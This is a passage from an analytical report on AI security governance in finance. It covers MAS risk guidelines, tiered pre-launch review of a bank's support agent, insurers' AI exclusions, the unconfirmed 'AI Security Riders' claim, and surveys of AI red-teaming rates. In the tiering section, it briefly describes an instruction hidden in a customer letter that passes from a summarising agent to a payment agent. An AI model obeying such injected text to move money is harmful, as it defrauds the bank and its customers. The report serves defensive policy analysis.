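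Banks have until October 2027 to prepare for the rules on oversight and risk management, and until October 2028 to prepare for controls over the AI life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft put testing under the life cycle controls. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for AI agents, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two resources from March 2026 that banks can use in the meantime, an MAS toolkit with case studies from financial institutions and a handbook on generative AI guardrails from Singapore's banking association.

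An examiner's wording matters as much as the wording of a security questionnaire. A bank can answer "Do you have a kill switch?" with a page from its incident plan. But if the examiner asks to see the switch turn off refunds on a test system, the bank has to make the switch work.

### How heavy should review be?

The case for heavy review is that incentives inside the bank are split, much as they are between a supplier and its customers. The customer service team gets the credit for shorter queues, while customers and the fraud department deal with stolen refunds. The team also has reason to ignore bad news, as the weather-software case suggests. An independent reviewer who can reject the project corrects for this. Heavy review also makes sense because an agent that moves money can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

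Supporters of lighter review can reply that a heavy process is not necessarily thorough. Reviewers with 60 projects in the queue may have time only to check that each form is complete, in which case the review delays the bank's projects without testing them.

Another argument for lighter review is that many uses of AI can do little harm, and delay costs money. Suppose the support agent would save the bank $50,000 a month, and a full review takes two months and costs $30,000. Including the lost savings, the review costs $130,000. If a successful attack would cost $4 million, the review pays for itself if it reduces the chance of one by at least 3.25 percentage points. For a tool that could lose the bank at most $50,000, a review with the same total cost could not pay for itself.

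Financial firms have made this case to governments. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, supported MAS's proportionate approach and wanted to avoid blanket requirements that hinder deployment. It also wanted MAS to focus more on AI that banks buy directly than on AI that their suppliers use to provide other services. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a US lobby group, asked for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" and for agency staff to learn more about AI, to ease concerns it considered unfounded.

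These groups' members would save money under lighter rules, though that does not make the argument wrong. A stronger objection is that the team that wants to launch a project often decides whether it is low-risk. A harmless tool can also become dangerous later. For example, an assistant that drafts replies for staff needs only one new permission to start sending them itself.

Scaling review to a system's access and autonomy tries to meet both sides' concerns. Access means the data and tools the system can reach, and autonomy means what it can do without a person's approval. MAS's draft used the related ideas of impact, complexity and reliance. For the bank, the tiers might look like this:

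| What the AI can do | Review before launch |
|---|---|
| Draft replies from public web pages, which staff check and send | An approved template and automated checks |
| Answer customers from their own records, without changing anything | A security review, with attempts to extract other customers' data |
| Change addresses and refund up to $50 | A red-team test of the whole system, then fixes and a repeat of the attacks that worked |
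| Refund any amount without staff approval | The same test by outsiders, a working off switch, and a risk team that can refuse the launch |

CrowdStrike recommends something similar for the lower tiers, which it calls "paved roads". These are designs and controls that a company approves in advance, so that teams can build within them without a full review each time. CrowdStrike says this cuts deployment times from weeks to days, but offers no data. The idea is still attractive because it gives teams a reason to choose safer designs. If customer service can launch in a week without the refund tool or in three months with it, it may leave refunds out of the first version.

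Tiers also have weaknesses. Teams will be tempted to describe an agent as read-only to get the quick review. Reviewers can guard against this by setting each agent's tier from its permissions in the bank's access records, not from the team's form, and by reviewing the agent again whenever it gains a new permission. Two low-tier systems can also be dangerous together, for example if one summarises customers' letters and another makes payments based on the summaries. An instruction hidden in a letter could pass from the first to the second, so reviewers would need to rate the pair as a single system that reads strangers' text and moves money.

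## Do insurers make cover depend on AI security testing?

Some insurers now ask companies how they govern AI, but there is little sign that any refuse cover because a system hasn't been red-teamed. Insurers have their own reason to care about testing, because if the bank's reviewers miss a weakness and a thief gets paid, the bank or the support agent's supplier may make an insurance claim.

### Excluding losses or requiring controls

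An insurer worried about AI can exclude AI losses from its policies. Or it can require controls by offering cover or a lower premium only to companies that have them.

Only the second directly rewards testing. An exclusion applies equally to a supplier that has spent years hardening its agent and to one that has never tested it. It does give the supplier an indirect reason to test, because the supplier must now bear its own losses. In the earlier worked example, testing cost the supplier $150,000 a year and saved it $40,000 of its own losses. If an insurer had been covering three-quarters of those losses, testing would have saved the supplier only $10,000. An exclusion would bring the saving back up to $40,000, which is still too little to justify the test.

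Requirements also vary in strength. If the bank's contract obliges the supplier to carry insurance, the supplier can lose the whole sale if an insurer refuses cover. A discount is a much weaker incentive. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026) cites analysts' projections that documented AI governance could reduce premiums by 10–20%, which is at most $20,000 for a company that pays $100,000 a year. That would pay for the $15,000 policy document in the worked example but not for the test, so a discount for "governance" mostly rewards paperwork unless the insurer specifies otherwise.

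### How far exclusions have spread

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, and an insurer might pay for a loss caused by AI if it resembled an ordinary one. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. According to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal or advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.

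Insurers can choose whether to use ISO's forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three ISO exclusions for AI. Joe Lam of Verisk, the company behind ISO, helped write them and told Insurance Journal that new exclusions tend to attract a lot of interest anyway. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt them rapidly but said in July that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do.

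The general liability exclusion matters little for most attacks on the support agent, because stolen refunds and leaked balances would usually lead to claims under other policies. Fenwick describes how insurers treat AI in several of those policies.

| Type of cover | A claim it might pay | How insurers treat AI |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | A customer sues because the agent defamed them | Standard exclusions exist, but their uptake is unclear |
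| Technology errors and omissions | The bank sues the supplier because the agent refunded thieves | Some insurers exclude AI errors, while others list the AI risks they cover |
| Cyber | The agent leaks customers' records | Many insurers treat AI as part of ordinary cyber risk |
| Directors and officers | Investors sue over false claims about the agent | Several insurers have "absolute" AI exclusions |
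| Employment practices | Rejected applicants sue over a biased hiring tool | Several insurers have "absolute" AI exclusions |

Sources disagree about how reliably cyber insurance covers AI risks. Fenwick considers it the most stable source of cover for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* says leading cyber insurers now confirm in writing that they cover AI, though often only up to a low limit. But *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that insurers are also adding broad AI exclusions to cyber policies at renewal.

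The best evidence comes from two RAND researchers, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, who read the policy forms that insurers file with US regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers had not declared a position on AI losses. The researchers identified these insurers by elimination, so they could have missed exclusions in policies that insurers do not have to file. Still, their work suggests that the general retreat from AI cover that some lawyers and brokers describe had not reached most of the market by September 2026.

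### Where the "AI Security Riders" claim comes from

Several websites say that insurers now use "AI Security Riders", which are additions to a policy that make cover depend on evidence of red-teaming. If so, insurers are making a stronger demand than Microsoft or the GSA does.

The claim dates from at least 13 January 2026, when the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) published *2026 Year in Preview*. The alert says insurers "have begun introducing" riders that require documented evidence of adversarial red-teaming, model-level risk assessments and specialised safeguards. It does not name an insurer, quote a clause or cite a source.

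Later versions add detail but no better evidence:

- ComplianceHub, a compliance website, describes the riders' requirements at length and warns that insurers may deny claims. It lists Wilson Sonsini among its sources, along with Questa AI, which sells software that removes sensitive data before an AI model sees it.
- Rom C, in *Your AI Pipeline Could Be Voiding Your Cyber Insurance. Here's the Fix*, says that removing sensitive data satisfies the riders, and recommends Questa AI's product. The post does not mention red-teaming.
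- Sneider credits the claim to Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, and to the law firm Wiley. The Carrier Management article appeared eight weeks after Wilson Sonsini's alert, so it cannot be the origin.

Wiley's Law360 article, *7 Predictions For Cyber Risk And Insurance In 2026* (2026), does not mention the riders. Sneider also quotes Wiley as predicting that insurers will require recognised AI frameworks "as a baseline for 'reasonable security'", but the quotation comes from Wilson Sonsini's alert. Sneider probably confused the two firms. Wiley's article instead predicts that cyber insurers will respond to AI risks with exclusions or lower limits. It names prompt injection as a new threat and finds no "marketwide response" so far.

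Most insurance policies are private, so Wilson Sonsini's lawyers may have seen a rider in a client's policy that isn't public. But none of the four accounts that describe the riders gives a form number or names an insurer that uses one. The ISO exclusion, by contrast, has a form number, CG 40 47 01 26, that anyone can ask their broker about. The claim that insurers demand red-teaming should count as unconfirmed until someone produces a form that requires it. A company that hears this claim from a vendor could ask its broker for the exact wording before buying anything.

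### What underwriters ask

Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a company and at what price, ask about AI. In January 2026 Dan Burke, who leads the cyber practice at the broker Woodruff Sawyer, told CFO Brew that underwriters were in the "early days" of examining companies' AI governance (*AI risks bring new scrutiny to cyber insurance policies*, 2026). They wanted to know how the company uses AI, what the risks are and how its incident plans have changed. They also wanted contracts with AI developers that limit the company's liability.

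Insurers' questions had changed little by October. In *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026), a consultant at the security firm Tevora said insurers were asking about guidelines for using AI, inventories of AI systems and procedures for evaluating risk. A company can answer all of these questions with documents.

Sneider's list of 20 questions is more revealing, because none of them asks whether anyone has tested the AI by attacking it. The list draws on insurers' application forms, brokers' guidance and insurers' public comments, and no single insurer asks all 20. The questions cover inventories, staff training, board reports, bias and human review, and one asks how the company checks AI outputs before they reach customers. Sneider believes in the riders, and so had good reason to include a question about attack testing if an application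 form contained one.

Others in the industry are similarly cautious. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, said in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that he could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Security Risks Challenge Cyber Insurers* goes further and says many insurers "are not yet ready to require and review evidence" of security for AI agents. Eder Ribeiro, who wrote it, directs incident response at TransUnion, so he has an interest in insurers taking these risks more seriously. But his claim makes sense, because an underwriter who requires a red-team report also needs someone who can judge it.

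Some underwriters look at the AI model itself. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*, one underwriter said the insurer researches public and private models and considers, among other things, how likely they are to produce discriminatory outputs. This could help an insurer compare customers that use different models, but not suppliers whose agents run on the same model with different permissions.

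An insurance application has one advantage over a bank's security questionnaire, because the insurer may refuse to pay after an attack if the company falsely said it had a control. A careless company therefore risks more by answering "yes" than a careful one does, which Spence's model requires for evidence to be informative. This works only if the question is specific enough for investigators to check the answer afterwards.

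### What happened with cyber insurance

People who expect insurers to improve AI security often cite cyber insurance as the precedent. Pain and Romanosky (2026) review its record in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives. They conclude that insurers have improved their customers' basic security, often by requiring minimum standards before offering cover, but that a larger role, in which insurers push customers to keep improving, "is yet to be fully realised". The second conclusion is more convincing because an insurers' association has little reason to understate its members' success.

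The evidence on whether insurers' requirements prevent incidents is harder to interpret. Pain and Romanosky report that payouts covered close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized policyholders, but this does not show whether the requirements prevented any incidents. Sneider cites data from the broker Marsh McLennan on thousands of organisations. Those with a tested incident plan were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event, but careful companies may both test their plans and avoid attacks for other reasons. Requiring a plan from a careless company might therefore reduce its risk by less.

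Even if the requirements worked, they covered controls that are easy for insurers to require. A common example is multifactor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way when they log in. It is cheap, and an insurer can ask which accounts have it. A red-team test of an AI agent costs more, has no pass mark and may be out of date once the model changes.

A lack of information has also held cyber insurers back. Pain and Romanosky say most still struggle to assess risk because they can see little of a customer's internal security and threats change quickly. Some customers avoid insurers' prevention services because they worry that sharing information will affect their price or cover. A red-team report would add to this worry, since it lists a company's weaknesses. A supplier that expects its insurer to read the report has a reason to order an undemanding test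 or skip testing.

Insurers know even less about AI losses. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that AI ranks second among business risks in a survey by the insurer Allianz but does not make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz thinks many AI losses are filed as cyber, directors' or product liability claims, and says most insurers are not yet set up to track them. An insurer that cannot count its AI losses cannot tell whether customers that red-team have fewer, so it has no basis for offering those customers a discount.

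Insurers that demand strict testing risk losing customers to competitors. If one insurer requires a $150,000 test and another accepts a form, most customers will choose the form. The strict insurer may keep only customers that had already tested. They are probably safer, but the insurer will need years of claims to find out. Sneider cites brokers' figures showing that premiums for companies with strong controls were flat or falling by up to 10%, which suggests that insurers were already competing for them. Pain and Romanosky want insurers to simplify applications so that more small companies buy cover. The cover would help those companies recover from attacks, but simpler applications leave less room for detailed questions.

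### Should insurers require testing anyway?

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay by contributors to the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should make full cover depend on good AI risk management, including adversarial testing, rather than exclude AI. According to the essay, insurers would then understand the risk better, careful companies would pay less, and the public would suffer fewer failures. It points to cyber insurance, which it describes as a central motivator for better security.

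Pain and Romanosky's review suggests that this overstates the precedent. The essay is also vague about what proof insurers should require, since it would let companies start with "documentation or evidence of governance mechanisms". An insurer could follow that advice and collect only written policies. One framework the essay recommends, the Federal Reserve's guidance on banks' models, has excluded generative AI since regulators revised it in April.

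Insurers also have reason to exclude AI because thousands of companies may build on the same model, so one new attack could produce thousands of claims at once. No customer can remove that shared risk by testing. A red-team test of the support agent might reduce losses from that agent, but the insurer might learn little from it about the shared risk. An insurer could cap what it pays for a failure of a widely used model and still offer better terms on cover for weaknesses the supplier controls, such as an agent's ability to refund any amount.

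CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify companies' AI risks against auditable standards. Insurers, which lack the expertise to do this, could then use these assessments instead of each hiring AI specialists, and a supplier could show the same assessment to several insurers. The scheme would encourage red-teaming only if the standards included test attacks on the deployed system.

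Insurers that specialise in AI may be the first to require security testing. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Munich Re and several start-ups sell separate AI liability policies with limits from $2 million to $50 million, and some insurance is linked to standards that include adversarial tests, such as AIUC-1. A start-up that sells little else has a strong reason to check its customers' security, because it cannot rely on profits from other policies to cover its losses if it misjudges AI risk. But premiums start at a few hundred dollars a year, which would not pay for an expert to read a red-team report, let alone for the test. Insurers are therefore most likely to require testing first for the largest policies, where premiums reach several hundred thousand dollars.

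## How many organisations test their AI systems, and what made them start?

Survey estimates of the share of organisations that check the security of their AI range from 24% to 96%, depending mostly on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. There is much less evidence on why organisations started checking, and most of it comes from people who sell security.

### What the surveys measured

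The lowest figure is from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, which found that 24% of businesses using or considering AI had security practices for managing its risks. The highest is from Pentera (2026), which sells automated attack testing. All but 4% of the large US companies it surveyed had added at least one AI scenario to their red-teaming.

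Two well-known figures fall between these. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Stephens's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't* describes a survey by HackerOne, a red-teaming vendor, in which 66% of security leaders said most of their AI systems undergo formal security testing.

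Three other surveys often come up in the same discussions. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) covers specific protections, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) covers policies. The third, by the security training organisation SANS Institute (2026), covers how security teams use AI.

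The table's last column gives the level each result reaches on the first section's five-level scale, which runs from having a policy (level 1) to fixing what the tests find (level 5). Text in quotation marks is the surveyors' own wording.

| Survey | Sample and date | Funder | Question | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 804 people in 92 countries, August–October 2025 | The Forum, working with Accenture | Is there a "process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them"? | 64% yes | 1 |
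| HackerOne, in Stephens | 303 security leaders, January–February 2026 | HackerOne | How many AI systems undergo formal security testing? | 66% said most | 3, if the tests are attacks |
| Pentera | 300 executives at US companies with at least 3,000 staff, December 2025 | Pentera | "During a penetration test, where do you direct the pentesters to target/test?" | 52% included AI | 2 |
| Pentera | Same | Pentera | Which "AI-related threat scenarios" does red-teaming cover? | 96% chose at least one | Unclear |
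| BCG | 302 security chiefs, 70 of them on this question, March 2026 | BCG and GLG | What are they "actively applying to secure AI systems, AI agents, or non-human identities"? | About 41% had formal AI governance and 16% detected prompt injection | 1 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals, summer 2025 | Google | Are there comprehensive AI security policies? | 26% yes | 1 |
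| SANS Institute | 536 practitioners and 57 leaders, 2026 | 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft | Does the team use AI in red-team work? | 61% yes | None |
| DSIT and Home Office | 2,112 UK businesses, August–December 2025 | UK government | Are there security practices for AI's risks? | 24% of those using or considering AI | 1 |

None of these results reaches level 4 or 5, which would require knowing whether companies retest after a change and repair what they find.

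### Why assessing a tool is not red-teaming

Suppose an analyst at the bank reads the SOC 2 report from the support agent's supplier, checks where the supplier stores data and approves the purchase. The bank can truthfully tell the World Economic Forum that it has a process for assessing AI tools, even though nobody has tested the agent with hostile instructions.

The Forum divides its 64% into organisations that review their tools periodically (40%) and those that assess them once (24%). A periodic review may not reach level 4, because it could consist of checking each year that a certificate is still valid. Organisations that do test their AI can also be left out of the 64%. A start-up that attacks its own product every night, but has no process for vetting the tools its staff buy, would have to answer "no".

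SANS's result is even easier to misread, because its press release says that red-teaming "moved from minority to majority practice in a single year". This refers to the share of practitioners who use AI to help with red-team work, which rose from 33% in 2025 to 61%. A tester who asks a chatbot to write phishing emails for an exercise against an ordinary office network would count. Similarly, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 48% of respondents had "tested AI capabilities in security", meaning they had tried using AI to detect or investigate attacks.

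Pentera did ask about red-teaming, but its list of scenarios included AI-generated phishing, in which an attacker uses AI to target an employee. Respondents who tested none of the scenarios had to choose "We have not yet added AI-related scenarios", which few executives would want to admit. Pentera's chart appears to show that 68% chose prompt injection. That is higher than the 52% who direct penetration testers at their AI, though some companies may test for prompt injection in a separate exercise. The 52% figure is more believable because AI was only one of about ten options in the list of penetration-testing targets.

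HackerOne's 66% figure depends on what its respondents consider a test. Stephens lists seven "testing methods" from the survey, including red-teaming, monitoring and guardrails. Monitoring can catch an attack and guardrails can limit the damage, but a company could use both without attacking its own system.

### Why the rates differ so widely

The samples differ at least as much as the questions. For *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, HackerOne surveyed only people who help to track, manage or test their organisation's AI, which excluded companies where nobody has that job. Participants also worked at organisations with at least $250 million in revenue. In the UK government's survey, 1,154 of the 2,112 businesses had fewer than 10 employees. The 24% with security practices for AI is a share of the businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, and those only considering it may have had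 nothing to protect yet. All three groups together made up 31% of businesses, so only about 7% of all UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI and had security practices for it.

Survey results depend strongly on which businesses are included. In the UK government's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 47% of businesses using AI had no security practices specific to it and 13% were unsure, which leaves up to 40% that had some. That figure can't be compared with the later 24% to show a decline, because it covers only businesses already using AI. The 350 participants also came from seven sectors, some of them chosen because they were likely to use AI heavily, according to Stedman, of the research firm that ran the survey.

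Senior people also tend to give more optimistic answers. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), based on data from the testing firm Cobalt, found that 57% of top executives thought their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing weaknesses, while only 15% of practitioners agreed. Pentera surveyed only executives and vice-presidents. Its report calls them all CISOs (chief information security officers), but 19% held that title, and some of the others may have known only roughly what their testers attack.

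The share of organisations that count as testing their AI falls sharply under a stricter threshold, even within a single survey. Business Wire's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* (2026), a press release from Cobalt, reports that only a third of organisations regularly assess the security of their AI. Williams (2026), in *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap*, reports that two-thirds of HackerOne's respondents formally test at least 61% of their AI systems, but that 89% of organisations lack "comprehensive" testing.

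HackerOne also advertises a 28-point "AI Security Gap", which it gets by subtracting the 66% who test most of their systems from the 94% who run more AI than a year ago. This figure means very little, because a company that added one AI system and tested it thoroughly belongs to both groups and isn't behind on testing.

By early 2026, probably about half of large US companies had tested their AI at least once. This estimate relies mainly on Pentera's survey figure of 52%. The true share could well be lower, because the respondents were executives and a testing firm paid for the survey. Smaller companies almost certainly test less.

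### What reasons do organisations give?

The most useful source on motives is DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey of 200 providers of software security services and 50 providers of AI security services. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked them how interested their clients were in various kinds of security service. Those who scored interest at eight or more out of ten then explained what was driving it, and could give several reasons:

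1. A large majority named the wish to protect against breaches, disruption or attacks through suppliers.
2. Over half named regulatory requirements.
3. Just under half named contractual obligations.

The AI security providers gave a broadly similar ranking, but at most 47 of them scored their clients' interest in any one area. Average scores were only 6.2 to 7.2, so the number who gave an eight or higher must have been fairly small.

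These are also sellers' impressions of their customers. A customer who needs a test for a contract may tell the tester that it wants to be secure, and both can be true. The supplier of the support agent might have worried about attacks for two years but ordered a test only when the bank asked for one. Its worry and its contract would both count as reasons on DSIT's list, but only the contract explains why it ordered the test when it did.

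Some of DSIT's other results suggest that outside pressure matters more than the ranking implies. Larger providers mentioned regulation and contracts more often, perhaps because their clients have more demanding customers. Software security providers gave a lack of regulatory or contractual pressure as one of the secondary reasons clients were uninterested, after clients' belief that they were already safe enough. Some providers also said that clients' interest can be limited when contract cycles drive it. When DSIT asked what would encourage providers to expand their services, 70% of AI security providers chose more demand from clients and 51% chose legislation. Providers would profit from either, but they would have less reason to put demand first if they already had plenty of customers.

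DSIT and the Home Office interviewed customers about Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate for basic protections such as firewalls and software updates. A small technology company was looking into it "purely because clients are asking for it". Other organisations wanted affordable insurance, or hoped the process would reveal gaps they had missed. These interviews are about ordinary cybersecurity, but are more convincing than the sellers' accounts because the customers were explaining their own decisions.

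The survey also shows that few customers can apply such pressure. Only 15% of UK businesses review the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, although 48% of large businesses do. A supplier to large companies is therefore much more likely to be asked about security than a supplier to small ones.

There is less evidence on the other possible motives. Williams reports that boards and senior executives want clearer evidence of oversight, but doesn't say how many tests this has prompted. The best example of internal pressure is still Casey's account of the bank whose auditors kept 50 AI projects waiting. SecurityBrief UK's *AI security drives demand for faster pentesting models* (2026) reports a Cobalt survey in which 85% of 150 security leaders saw penetration testing as either a core compliance requirement or an important way to validate their defences. That figure combines compliance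 and validation, the two motives it would be most useful to separate.

### Pentera's figure for insurers

In Pentera's survey, 44% of executives said their cyber insurer requires proof that they penetration-test their AI, 52% said it does not, and 4% were unsure. Pentera concludes only that insurers' requirements are not yet uniform. But if the 44% is accurate, insurers could already be prompting a good deal of AI testing in large US companies.

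That conflicts with the evidence in the previous section, where no list of underwriters' questions included an attack test and nobody could point to a policy that required one. The most likely explanation is that many of Pentera's respondents were thinking of ordinary penetration tests. Every company in the survey spends at least $50,000 a year on them, and an executive who knows that the insurer receives a report might assume the report covers AI. Only 4% were unsure about such a specific detail of their insurance, which is also suspicious. Still, 300 large companies may have seen terms that aren't public, so the figure is worth following up.

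Pentera could do part of that follow-up with the answers it already has. If insurers cause AI testing, companies whose insurers require it should have penetration testers test their AI far more often than the 52% average. If their rate is close to the average, either the requirement doesn't exist in the form respondents described or it isn't changing what companies do.

Pentera also observes that companies test AI more often than they name it as a top concern. Respondents could choose only three concerns but as many testing targets as they liked, so almost anything would appear to be tested more often than it was named as a top concern. The gap therefore doesn't show that companies test carefully and broadly, as Pentera suggests, or that outside demands are making them test something they don't worry about.

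### Is governance the "strongest predictor" of readiness?

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey seems to offer better evidence that internal rules lead to action. The Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) describes AI governance as the strongest predictor of AI readiness. The supporting figures, many of them in the Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025), compare organisations by how complete their policies are.

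| Share that reports | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early adoption of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Having tried AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |
| Training staff on AI tools | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Confidence in protecting AI systems | 48% | 23% | 16% |

"Readiness" here means using AI, training people to use it and feeling confident about it. None of the four measures involves attacking an AI system, so a company could score well on all of them without ever red-teaming one. Confidence is a particularly poor substitute for testing, since a company that has never tested its agent may feel more confident than one whose tests have found many failures.

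Calling governance the "strongest predictor" would normally mean that analysts had compared it with other possible predictors, such as company size, and found that it did best. The published comparisons give percentages for one factor at a time, so they show only that governance and the outcomes it is said to predict tend to occur together. The Alliance's summary uses the more accurate word "correlate" in its next sentence.

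Company size alone could explain much of the pattern. In the UK government's survey, 31% of micro businesses have a formal cybersecurity policy and 14% train staff in cybersecurity, compared with 89% and 84% of large businesses. Businesses with policies would therefore do far more training than those without, even if the policies had no effect on it.

In a hypothetical group of 300 companies, 100 are large. Half of the large companies use AI agents, as do a tenth of the small ones. Large companies in this group are more likely to have a policy, but having one doesn't affect whether a company uses agents.

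| | With a policy | Of these, use agents | Without a policy | Of these, use agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 large companies | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 small companies | 20 | 2 | 180 | 18 |
| All 300 | 80 | 32 (40%) | 220 | 38 (17%) |

Companies with a policy are more than twice as likely to use agents, which is similar to the Alliance's result, but the policy did not cause the difference. Comparing large companies only with other large companies shows this, because the difference disappears.

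Budget and sector could work the same way. Pentera found that average security spending rises from $1.7 million a year at companies with 3,000 to 5,000 employees to $3.36 million at those with 10,000 or more, and the largest companies are also more than twice as likely to have deployed AI broadly (31% compared with 12%). A bank may have policies because its supervisors expect them, and AI agents because it has thousands of customer calls to answer.

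The cause could also run in the opposite direction, since a company that has just launched an agent has more reason to finish a policy on agents than a company with no AI. Or the same respondents may take a generous view of everything their organisation does. The World Economic Forum found that 70% of chief executives who consider their companies highly resilient say they involve security staff in purchasing, compared with 31% of those who consider their companies insufficiently resilient. For assessing suppliers' security, the figures are 59% and 31%.

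Governance may well still help, because a company with an owner for each AI system and a rule about testing should find it easier to get those systems tested. The Alliance could make a much stronger case by publishing the same table separately for large and small organisations. Surveying the same companies again, to see whether they adopted the policies or the agents first, would strengthen it further.

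### What else could explain the growth since 2025?

The rise from 37% to 64% in the World Economic Forum's survey is the most quoted evidence that organisations are paying more attention to AI security. Part of the rise may come from a change in who answered. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents and the 2026 edition had 804, and the Forum did not follow the same organisations from one year to the next.

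Differences between the samples probably don't explain the whole rise. Suppose 80% of large organisations and 30% of small ones assess their AI tools, and neither rate changed. The share of large organisations in the sample would then have to jump from 14% to 68% to move the overall result from 37% to 64%. A shift that big is unlikely, so organisations probably changed what they do, or at least what they report. Pressure from customers and regulators is one possible reason, but there are at least four others.

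News of attacks may have prompted some companies to act. In the UK government's interviews, organisations said that recent high-profile attacks had made cybersecurity a higher priority. But the share of businesses that trained staff stayed at 19%, which suggests that attention does not always lead to action. It is hard to say how many organisations have had an AI incident themselves. HackerOne found that 84% had experienced an AI-related attack or vulnerability within a year, but its categories included hallucinations, which can occur without an attacker. In Cobalt's survey, reported by Lagonsin, one in five had experienced a security incident involving a language model.

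Stephens reports that 78% of HackerOne's respondents now run AI agents, which gives them more to lose from an attack. Some organisations may also have answered "no" to the Forum's question in 2024 because they had no AI tools to assess. Once they bought their first tool, they could start answering "yes" without having become any more careful.

**Cheaper tools** may have led some companies to start testing. Vectra AI's *AI red teaming explained* mentions two free, open-source tools for attacking AI systems, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak. In the earlier worked example, testing costs $150,000 and saves the supplier $40,000. If automation cut the cost below $40,000, the supplier would test without any demand from the bank. *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone* (Schmidt and Xu, 2026), by analysts at the research firm Gartner, argues that robust automated red-teaming is becoming a baseline for AI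 vendors. But it responds to a July 2026 launch, which came months after most of these surveys and so can only help to explain later growth.

**Bundling by large security vendors.** A company may get AI security features because a vendor adds them to a product the company already pays for. In a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, described on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, 93% of respondents preferred to buy new security capabilities as part of a broader platform. BCG found that 63% of its respondents use AI tools from the large platform vendors, but these tools use AI for security work and don't test AI systems. Among Pentera's respondents, 75% protect their AI with general security products and only 11% have dedicated tools. If a vendor adds an automatic scan of AI systems in a software update, thousands of its customers could start reporting that they assess their AI without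 having decided to do so.

All of these probably contributed. Growth in AI use seems the strongest explanation for the Forum's result, because it gives more organisations something to assess and increases the losses they could suffer. Bundling could matter more in surveys that count any kind of scan as a test. Customer demand may still have determined when a company acted or how thoroughly.

### A study that could separate the causes

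Researchers could learn more by comparing suppliers that differ only in when a customer's demand reaches them. Asking companies for their reasons again would add little, because most have several.

Suppose a large bank announces on 1 October that, starting in January, every AI supplier must submit the results of an attack test at its next annual renewal. Some suppliers renew between January and March, and others between the following October and December. Because renewal dates mostly depend on when a contract happened to begin, both groups should see the same news, have access to the same tools and add agents at about the same rate.

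Researchers would record how many suppliers in each group ran a test in the six months before the announcement and in the six months after it. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Suppliers | Tested, April–September | Tested, October–March | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Renew January–March | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Renew October–December | 20% | 30% | +10 points |

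The second group's 10-point rise is an estimate of what would have happened without an imminent deadline. Subtracting it from the first group's 30-point rise gives the deadline's effect, 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 30%, the researchers would need roughly 90 suppliers in each group. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 350 in each, which only a very large buyer, or several buyers working together, could provide.

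The researchers should count a test only if they can see its date, the attacks and the results. Otherwise, suppliers that only bought a policy document would look the same as those that tested. The researchers should also check again a year later, since a supplier might test once to meet the deadline and never again.

The main weakness is that suppliers in the second group know their deadline is coming, so some may test early. Others may already be testing because another customer requires it. Both would make the bank's demand look less effective than it is. The bank could reduce early testing by giving each supplier its deadline privately, and researchers could account for other customers' demands by asking suppliers who else requires tests. Ideally, the bank would assign the early deadlines at random.

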